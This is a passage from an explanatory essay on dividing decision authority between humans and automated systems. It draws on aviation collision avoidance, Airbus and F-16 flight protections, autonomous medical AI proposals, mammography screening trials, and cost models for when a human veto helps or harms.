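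On most aircraft a pilot still flies the avoidance manoeuvre by hand, although Airbus offers a version in which the autopilot does it. The machine's instruction therefore overrides the controller's only if the pilot follows it, and pilots often follow it inaccurately. The machine also needs working transponders. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder was not transmitting collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil. Neither crew received an advisory, and all 154 people on the 737 died.

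### Limits that a pilot can or cannot exceed

Unlike a resolution advisory, which takes priority over the controller, Airbus's flight limits take priority over the pilot. On the A320 and later Airbus airliners, the pilot's sidestick sends a request to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers limit the angle of attack. They also limit the bank angle to 67 degrees, the pitch to 30 degrees nose-up or 15 degrees nose-down, and the load on the airframe to about 2.5 times gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick.

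The pilot of a Boeing 777 feels resistance at the aircraft's limits but can push past them. If the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level, but the pilot can keep turning it to bank further. Near a stall, the control column becomes harder to pull, and the pilot can overcome that too.

The main argument for the hard limits is that they save time. A crew that sees a mountain ahead may have only seconds to climb. On an Airbus, the pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back and get close to the best climb the aircraft can manage without stalling. With soft limits, the pilot must judge by feel how hard to pull to clear the mountain without stalling. The case for soft limits is Billings's argument about emergencies that designers did not foresee.

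Airbus's full flight protections apply only in normal operation. When sensors fail or disagree, the computers switch to modes with fewer protections and return authority to the pilots, who may be confused by the same failure. This happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked its speed sensors. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

The flight computers can also enforce a limit that the aircraft has not reached. In 2008 the computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, acted on false angle-of-attack data from a faulty unit and twice pitched the nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. Boeing's remedy for the 737 MAX was to compare sensors, which reduces this danger but does not remove it, since the A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors.

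Accident records do not show which philosophy is safer, because accidents in which the limits mattered are rare and Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways.

### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hard turns can make a pilot black out or lose track of which way is up, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

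The software predicts the aircraft's path from its position, speed and performance, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground and almost no time remains to avoid it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. In one case recorded on video, a student flying an F-16 passed out during a hard manoeuvre, and the system was already levelling the aircraft when he came round and pulled up harder.

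Auto GCAS waits so long because fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. Earlier systems triggered at a set altitude, which could be too late in a steep, fast dive. The designers of Auto GCAS used time instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They had pilots fly at the ground from many angles and found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. By then, an alert pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so.

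Air Combat Command, the branch of the US Air Force that runs its fighter units, lists three requirements for the collision-avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order helps explain why pilots accept the system, since they would soon switch off one that often took the controls needlessly.

Pilots can still override the automatic recovery, but engineers narrowed that power after testing. At first pilots could override a recovery at any time, because they insisted on final authority over their aircraft. Test flights then showed that a wrong movement of the stick lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. To prevent such accidental interference, the test team locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder or cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

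Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, reported on 2 December 2026 in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*. Israel will soon install the system on its F-16s. The US Navy will fit it to two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind.

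These figures come from organisations that built the system, but the saves are convincing because each aircraft was a fraction of a second from being unrecoverable. The saves are weaker evidence for letting a machine overrule someone, because an unconscious pilot does not disagree with the software and a distracted one would agree if he looked up.

### Better judgement, with no emergency

A patient who can wait a week for a diagnosis gives the doctor plenty of time to think. To justify letting a machine prevail here, it has to judge better. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that it soon will in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA that drew the American Medical Association's reply. Their argument runs as follows:

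1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing out information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving fast while reliance on it threatens doctors' skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it is also better than the two together.
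4. So at these tasks, AI alone is likely to give better care than a doctor, with or without AI.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out several of the studies they cite for the first premise:

| AI system | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | 159 simulated consultations | Physicians judging the medical histories rated 85% of AMIE's favourably, against 50% of the doctors' |
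| OpenAI's o3 | 377 complex real cases | Ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60%; 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator | 56 difficult cases, with a budget for tests | Correct about four times as often as doctors, at 19.1% lower cost per case |
| A voice assistant for adjusting insulin | A randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes | Patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care |

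Most of these tests differ from ordinary practice in ways that favour the software. The doctors in Microsoft's study worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. AMIE talked to simulated patients by text, with unlimited time, as the commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026) points out. The insulin trial is better evidence because it measured outcomes in real patients, but it included only 32 and covered one narrow task.

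The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that AI's superiority "remains unproven" in real medicine, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, also finds that most studies use written or simulated cases, which do not establish safety in actual care. But most of the studies the essay reviews probably understate what current systems can do, because their results do not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

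The case against a human final say depends on the third premise. Without it, a hospital could accept that AI diagnoses better than doctors and still have a doctor check every result. The paper cites two reviews of studies that compared people, AI and the two together to support this premise. Emanuel also argued to Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has few errors to find and could make many correct answers wrong.

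The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor catches and puts right, and *w* the share of its correct results that the doctor wrongly overrides. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the doctor catches half the software's errors. If the software is right 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the doctor fixes 25. The doctor can then wrongly override up to 25 of the 950 correct results, or 2.6%, before checking does more harm than good. If the software is right 99.9% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.05%, or one wrongful override in 2,000 correct results. Few people are disciplined enough to stay under that limit. The essay cites research in which people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate.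 This tendency was strongest among highly trained experts.

But most of medicine doesn't have software that is right 99.9% of the time. On the complex cases in the table, o3's first choice was wrong 40% of the time, which leaves plenty of errors for a doctor to catch. Doctors may not recognise these errors, though, since they found the right diagnosis in only 15.9% of such cases. The formula also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a needless test.

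Medical Economics reports substantial caveats from the authors themselves:

- Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and current rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone on real patients.
- In a few recent studies, doctors matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features.
- Tests designed to trip up language models show that they can still behave unpredictably.
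- Many cognitive tasks are part of physical procedures, such as surgery and childbirth, that robots cannot yet perform by themselves.

Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, which makes o3. Readers have good reason to want independent evidence for the first premise. The reviews supporting the third premise come from other researchers.

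### A licence for software

If software is to treat patients without a doctor, someone has to decide which software is good enough. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, 29 April 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel propose licensing AI agents, much as authorities license doctors, to make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* includes an interview in which Bergman explains how this would work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors:

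1. The system takes the three-part US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty exams, and must score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined range of work. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
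4. The licence lasts one or two years, with continuous monitoring, and the system hands over any case that looks serious or falls outside its range.

A new federal office funded by developers' fees would issue the certification, and states would have to accept it. Only Congress could create such a scheme.

The exams are probably the least informative step, since language models have done well on medical licensing questions for years, but that hasn't proved they are safe with patients. Bergman himself cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting dangerous infections, to warn hospitals that a vendor's good results may not carry over to their own patients. The supervised period would test whether the results carry over.

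His main argument, which also differs from the essay's, is that software that assists doctors can only stretch the existing supply of them, while software that works alone adds to it. A patient who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment can benefit from a competent system even if it doesn't outperform a doctor, with or without AI. Wachter's book describes AI-aided physicians as the highest tier of care and AI alone as medicine's "economy class". The JAMA essay explicitly rejects that view, yet Wachter and Emanuel wrote the licensing proposal together.

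Under this scheme people would give up the final say over individual patients but keep it over the system, because they could restrict its licence or refuse to renew it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) describes an earlier version of the idea. The paper responded to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without a human signature, and said independent practice might "still be a stretch". Utah has since passed a law allowing AI to prescribe some drugs, according to Penn LDI.

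### Where machines already decide

US regulators first let software issue a diagnostic result by itself in screening for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before a person notices any change in vision. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

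The trial behind that decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of the eye disease, at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff took the photographs after brief training, and the software either gave a result or prompted them to take better images. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without knowing the software's results.

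Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the targets set beforehand, 85% and 82.5%, but the software still missed about one affected person in eight. The trial showed that the software was good enough for a defined task. It did not show whether the software judged better than doctors, because it did not compare them on the same job. The software may still be a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip their yearly eye examination.

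The company now sells the system as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared competing products. American insurers also have a billing code for autonomous retinal screening, even though payment systems generally have no category for care without a clinician, according to the medical reference service epocrates in its summary of the JAMA essay. The software's authority matters most when it finds nothing, because the patient might not have another eye exam until the next screening.

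ChestLink, a European product from Oxipit, has similar authority over chest X-rays. It writes the reports on scans it can classify as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. According to *Beyond autonomy*, it detects 99.9% of abnormal scans and can report 36.4% of normal ones without a radiologist. A Danish study of 1,529 patients, which the commentary cites, found lower rates of 99.1% and 28%. Radiologists in that study had identified only about 72% of the abnormal scans in their own reports, so having a radiologist check the software's normal reports would not necessarily have made them safer.

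Even this commentary, which argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors, accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal X-rays. It opposes autonomy for complex diagnosis and treatment, partly because components that work well separately can work badly together. In a Stanford experiment it describes, a system built from the best AI agent for each step of a diagnosis was 67.7% accurate, compared with 77.4% for a system of weaker agents that worked together better. This is a good reason not to assume that AI can manage a whole case because it succeeds at separate tasks.

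Software in robotaxis already has the final say over driving. On 24 June 2026, governments at a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also have their safety management audited, monitor their vehicles' performance after launch, and equip each vehicle to record safety data.

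A competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, since drunk, tired and distracted people cause many crashes. It is also harder to apply, because regulators have to decide what a competent driver would have done in each situation. The rule does not require the software to outperform a human and machine driving together, so a manufacturer can meet it without answering the JAMA essay's central question.

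The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. Passengers cannot take over the driving in a vehicle without these controls, so regulators have to judge the software before it carries anyone. The recorded data lets them check later whether they judged correctly.

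## The case for assigning authority case by case

A pilot planning a diversion has minutes to think, while a pilot about to hit another aircraft has seconds. Many engineers think it is a mistake to look for one answer that covers both, and would give the human the final say over some decisions and the machine over others. In some designs, authority would pass between them during a single task.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, has worked on this idea for decades, partly with Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-level scale of automation. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) start from Billings's human-centred approach but argue that a machine may sometimes have to take control without being asked, because a person can misread a situation, or understand it correctly and still respond too slowly.

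An older approach relied on a fixed comparison of people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list in which people were better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines were better at responding quickly and handling routine work. The list also gave people the advantage in long-term memory, so it is now dated. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, adds that even an accurate list would mislead designers, since someone who is better than a machine at the start of a shift may be worse after long hours or under time pressure. Designers therefore have to decide who does what and when. Airline pilots already divide their work this way: they usually fly the take-off themselves, let the automation manage the climb while they steer, often hand over both tasks in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

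### Comparing expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to choose between a person and a machine for one kind of task, detecting a failure. Either of them can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The designer needs both error rates for each candidate, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability that a failure occurs at all. If costs are measured against a correct decision, the expected cost of each candidate is

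(chance of a failure × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (chance of no failure × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

and the one with the lower total gets the task.

Error rates alone are not enough to decide whether the human or the machine should have the final say. Suppose a machine misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm 2% of the time when nothing is wrong, while a human misses 20% of failures but raises a false alarm only 0.1% of the time. If one occasion in 1,000 involves a failure, the human makes about one error per 1,000 occasions and the machine about 20. The machine is still the better choice if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for an engine fire. If failures are ten times as common, a miss needs to do only about ten times as much harm.

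The method makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who disagree about whether a human or a machine should watch for engine fires may agree about the error rates but differ over how bad a false alarm is. Its weakness is that somebody must supply all these numbers, and data is scarcest for the rarest failures, which matter most. It also compares a human alone with a machine alone, whereas most disputes about the final say are about one checking the other.

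### Stopping a take-off

Inagaki's best-known example is an engine failure during the take-off run. Below a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing.

The rule is simple but hard to apply. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and begin to close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Some pilots run off the end of the runway after trying to stop when they should have continued.

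Inagaki built a probability model of this decision in which the sensor can be wrong, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the cost of a mistake depends on the circumstances. Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

- Well below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
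- Between the two, the better choice depends on the situation.

Hesitation becomes more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up. At low speed, a pilot who takes an extra second to recognise a false alarm still has plenty of runway, but near V1 the same delay can turn a safe stop into an overrun. The proof depends on how accurate the model is, though, and designers would most like an answer for the middle range of speeds.

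Inagaki also asked what it would take to leave the pilot in charge throughout. Cockpits display the message "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, and pilots under pressure sometimes misinterpret it. In the model, the pilot can keep authority at all times only if the display instead shows "Go" or "Abort". This leaves the human the final say but automates more of the decision. In experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority was transferred.

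Aircraft designers have already taken part of the decision to abort a takeoff away from pilots. On some aircraft, if an engine catches fire after V1, the speed beyond which a takeoff should not be aborted, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. The delay makes the crew less likely to attempt a stop, which at that speed is more dangerous than the fire.

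### Acting on a driver's behalf

A system that shifts authority also needs a trigger. The person could ask for help, but the engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1988 that people need help most when they are too busy to ask for it. In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, people managed their tasks more efficiently if they chose when to switch the automation on, but in another, tired people were less likely to switch it on even when they were supposed to.

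Inagaki and Sheridan considered two situations in which a car could act without being asked. In the first, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. The chances of preventing a crash are:

- **Warning:** chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting that the driver has not braked × chance that the driver responds in time
- **Automatic braking:** chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting that the driver has not braked

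Automatic braking does at least as well as a warning because it removes the last factor, the driver's response. If the three factors had invented values of 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning would prevent about 66% of crashes, the product of all three, and automatic braking would prevent about 94%, the product of the first two.

When the computer detects a danger that isn't there, a warning is annoying, but hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce such mistakes by waiting as long as possible and collecting more data before it brakes. It can wait longer to brake than to warn, because a warning must leave the driver time to react. The F-16's ground-collision system also takes advantage of being able to act later than a warning could.

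In the second situation, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer may infer this from the driver's frequent glances at the side mirror, which is much less reliable than checking whether the driver has pressed the brake. It can give a warning, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or briefly ignore the driver's steering. Inagaki and Sheridan call the last two soft and hard protection, and they resemble Boeing's and Airbus's limits, respectively. Hard protection prevents the most crashes, but it also stops a driver from making a safe and perhaps necessary manoeuvre if the computer is wrong.

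Inagaki and colleagues tested these designs in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more crashes than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so false alarms did not cause this reluctance, but on real roads they would be another reason for it.

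Strict human control would rule out even the version drivers liked. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic required drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances", and Inagaki and Sheridan point out that automatic braking is hard to reconcile with a rule that the human must always be in control.

### When a veto helps

The same reasoning gives a simple test for whether a human should be able to block a machine's action. Suppose the machine proposes an action, such as a climb or a further examination, and will carry it out unless a person stops it. Five numbers matter:

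- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is right.
- *a* is the chance that the human blocks a right action.
- *b* is the chance that the human blocks a wrong one.
- *M* is the cost of a needed action not taken.
- *F* is the cost of a needless action.

With no veto, the only mistakes are needless actions, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. With a veto, the human stops a share *b* of those, which saves (1 − *p*) × *b* × *F*. But the human also blocks a share *a* of the right actions, which adds *p* × *a* × *M*. The veto therefore helps only if

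(1 − *p*) × *b* × *F* > *p* × *a* × *M*

If both mistakes are equally bad, *M* and *F* cancel out, leaving the earlier test of whether a doctor should check a diagnosis.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | *p* | *a* | *b* | *M* | *F* | Cost the veto saves | Cost the veto adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 0.4 | 27 | The machine should act |
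| Screening flag, attentive reader | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 50 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 | The veto helps |
| Screening flag, less attentive reader | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | The veto harms |

In the collision example, the pilot blocks 80% of the machine's bad advice. The veto still does far more harm than good, because the machine is usually right and blocking a correct manoeuvre can be fatal. The veto would be worthwhile only if the pilot blocked no more than about one in 225 correct instructions.

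The screening software is wrong nine times out of ten when it flags a scan. Its flags are still worth having, since overlooking a cancer is 50 times as harmful as a needless recall. A radiologist with a veto can improve the system, but must reject at least 28% of the false flags to outweigh the harm from real cancers that the veto lets through. The same veto can therefore help in one clinic and do harm in another, depending on how the radiologists perform. Designers have to measure how often people reject false flags and how often they reject correct ones in the task in question, and a shorter deadline or a worse display can change both rates.

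The rule covers only actions that the machine proposes. If the software fails to flag a tumour, there is nothing to veto, and the patient depends on someone who can act without a prompt. The rule also ignores delay. Waiting for approval slows every action, including those the human approves, and the veto's net benefit has to exceed the harm from that delay. In collision avoidance, the delay alone could rule out requiring human approval.

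Nor does the rule cover values that are not costs, such as a patient's right to refuse an operation.

The five numbers also affect one another. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of people working with automatic alarms, shows that the usual alarm setting, the threshold at which the alarm performs best by itself, does not give the best performance once a person is checking it. The result depends heavily on how the person's strategy interacts with the threshold. A hospital that adds a radiologist to a system designed to work alone may therefore need to adjust the software too.

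### Deferral in medicine

Under a deferral rule, a system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. ChestLink does this with chest X-rays, reporting those it can confidently classify as normal. Deferral avoids many disagreements because the rule assigns each case before the person and the machine can reach conflicting conclusions about it.

An influential early method was CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023. Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer* describes it as an add-on that leaves a hospital's existing diagnostic software unchanged. It works roughly as follows:

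1. The diagnostic software gives each scan a score for how likely disease is.
2. CoDoC looks at past cases with a known outcome and compares how accurate the software and the clinicians were at each range of scores.
3. For a new scan, it accepts the software's result if the score falls in a range where the software did better, and otherwise sends the scan to clinicians.

For example, if clinicians had done better than the software on scans with middling scores, CoDoC would let the software decide only the scans with very low or very high scores.

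On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two readers check each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But these results were reconstructed from old records, and Google DeepMind described the medical settings as hypothetical.

A deferral rule learned from old cases can also fail when new cases differ. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography software in the British health service. The researchers ran the software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They had to reset its thresholds because the data differed from those in the earlier tests. If the software had been deciding which scans a person would see, the old thresholds would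 have misrouted some of them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that varying the human's role can work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For roughly the riskiest 1%, the researchers told radiologists to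 recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The researchers wanted it to make them slower to recall women at low risk and quicker to recall women at high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning the marks on.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
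|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 29% more cancers detected per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

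Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard.

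The share of cancers caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. That increase would overstate the benefit if many of the additional cancers were harmless, but this is less of a concern because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive tumours that are most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though the researchers present these figures only as descriptive.

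Radiologists kept the final say over every recall. The software determined how many readers each woman in its group had, and more than nine in ten had one instead of two. The trial therefore supports matching the amount of human checking to the risk. It didn't test letting the software clear the low-risk women by itself, and it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks.

The radiologists used their authority freely, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest-risk category despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final decision to keep false positives down. That is probably right for most of the 400 or so women not recalled, but some of those overrides may have been wrong.

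*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, which gave the software a different role. Radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. If the software's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The software could trigger a discussion but could not decide the case, which seems a sensible answer to the problem of silent disagreement.

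MASAI is now influencing practice. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial took place in one country, covered a single screening round and might have gone differently with less experienced radiologists. Most of the radiologists in MASAI had read thousands of mammograms a year. Their habits could also change after years of working with the AI's scores.

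### A digital air traffic controller

In European en-route airspace, two controllers usually manage each sector together. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built an AI system, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), that could take over much of one controller's work. Engel, Jung and Wozny (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Digital Air Traffic Controller”*, explain that DIRC can guide a flight through the sector, change its level, detect and resolve conflicts, and hand the flight to the next sector, without needing a controller's approval for each action. It also estimates whether a flight is becoming too complex for it to handle safely, and can ask the human for help or alert them to something urgent.

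This goes further than SMART, which only makes recommendations, and further than a US National Research Council committee was willing to go in the 1990s. After much debate, the committee concluded that machines could gather and analyse most of the information in air traffic control, but that controllers should make nearly all the decisions.

In early tests, one controller working with DIRC handled up to 80% of a sector's maximum traffic. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum in simulations. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part in the exercises, and that the aim is for one controller to be able to run a sector.

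The motive is a shortage of controllers. Engel and colleagues at DLR assume that DIRC can take over 35% of a controller's workload and estimate that this could save European air traffic services up to €560 million a year in staff costs.

The 25% increase is the best result from DLR's own simulations of a prototype. It shows that sharing tasks can increase capacity, but not how to resolve conflicts between the two controllers. If DIRC tells one aircraft to climb while the human plans to send another through the same level, the two decisions may each be reasonable but dangerous together. At 125% of normal traffic, the human also has less time to notice the conflict. If DIRC fails at that moment, one person is left with more traffic than two people are now allowed to handle.

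### Who has control now?

The main objection to shifting authority is that it can become unclear whether the human or the machine has it. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. He knew the mode was on but did not cancel it correctly, and continued trying to land. The harder he pushed the nose down, the more strongly the autopilot acted to raise it. The crash killed 264 people, although either the pilot or the autopilot could probably have flown the aircraft safely alone.

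A less dramatic version of this problem can happen in any car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If another car cuts in, the driver may assume that the system has detected it and wait for the car to slow down. But if the system is still following the original vehicle, neither brakes for the new one. Frequent changes of control make matters worse. In one experiment that Inagaki describes, control of a tracking task switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and the shortest cycles disrupted performance.

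According to Aerospace America, aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett wants designers to coordinate the roles of human and machine explicitly, rather than just divide the functions between them. She concedes that such a system is harder to design than one that works independently.

Defenders of shifting authority reply that these are failures of design. The cruise control can display which car it is following. A system can let the person take back control by pushing harder, as soft protection does, instead of treating the push as a disturbance. Person and machine can also tell each other what they intend to do, although this takes effort when the person has the least to spare. The machine can instead predict the person's intentions, which saves that effort but can cause new surprises when the prediction is wrong.

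These replies work better for some systems than for others. In deferral, authority is assigned before anyone reads the scan, so there is little to be confused about. A resolution advisory also changes who has authority, but every pilot and controller can learn the rule in advance, and the confusion before the Überlingen collision arose because the rules were unclear then. The objection is much stronger against proposals to shift control according to a computer's estimate of the operator's workload, based on signs such as heart rate or pupil size. A pilot on the runway is already watching the airspeed and can see V1 approaching, but has no comparable way to see that a computer is about to classify him as overloaded.

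## The case that a human final say often exists only on paper

The arguments for human authority, for machine authority and for dividing authority between the two all assume that a person who has the final say can use it. Some lawyers, doctors and social scientists think this assumption is often wrong. A hospital or government agency can give someone the final say, but if that person has no time to examine the machine's output, or no way to tell when it is wrong, the output will take effect almost every time.

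### How a weak safeguard lets bad software in

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes the general argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies on software that helps governments make decisions. Some prohibit leaving a decision to the software alone. Others require that officials be free to depart from its advice, or that they play a "meaningful" part in the decision. All of the policies rely on people to notice and correct the software's mistakes, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do this.

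That would make the policies useless, and Green thinks they also do harm. A promise of human oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept flawed or controversial software, even though the flaws remain. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

Wisconsin's supreme court used the reasoning he objects to in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges remained free to disagree with the score. But a judge who doesn't know how the software produced a score has little basis for disagreeing with it.

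The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose a hospital will tolerate errors in 3% of cases, and a vendor offers a program that is wrong in 8%. The hospital would normally turn it down, but the vendor points out that a doctor will check every result. The hospital assumes that she will catch three-quarters of the errors, leaving 2%, and buys the program. If she catches only a quarter, 6% get through, twice what the hospital was prepared to accept. Her review reduces the number of errors, but the hospital bought the program only because it expected her to catch more of them.

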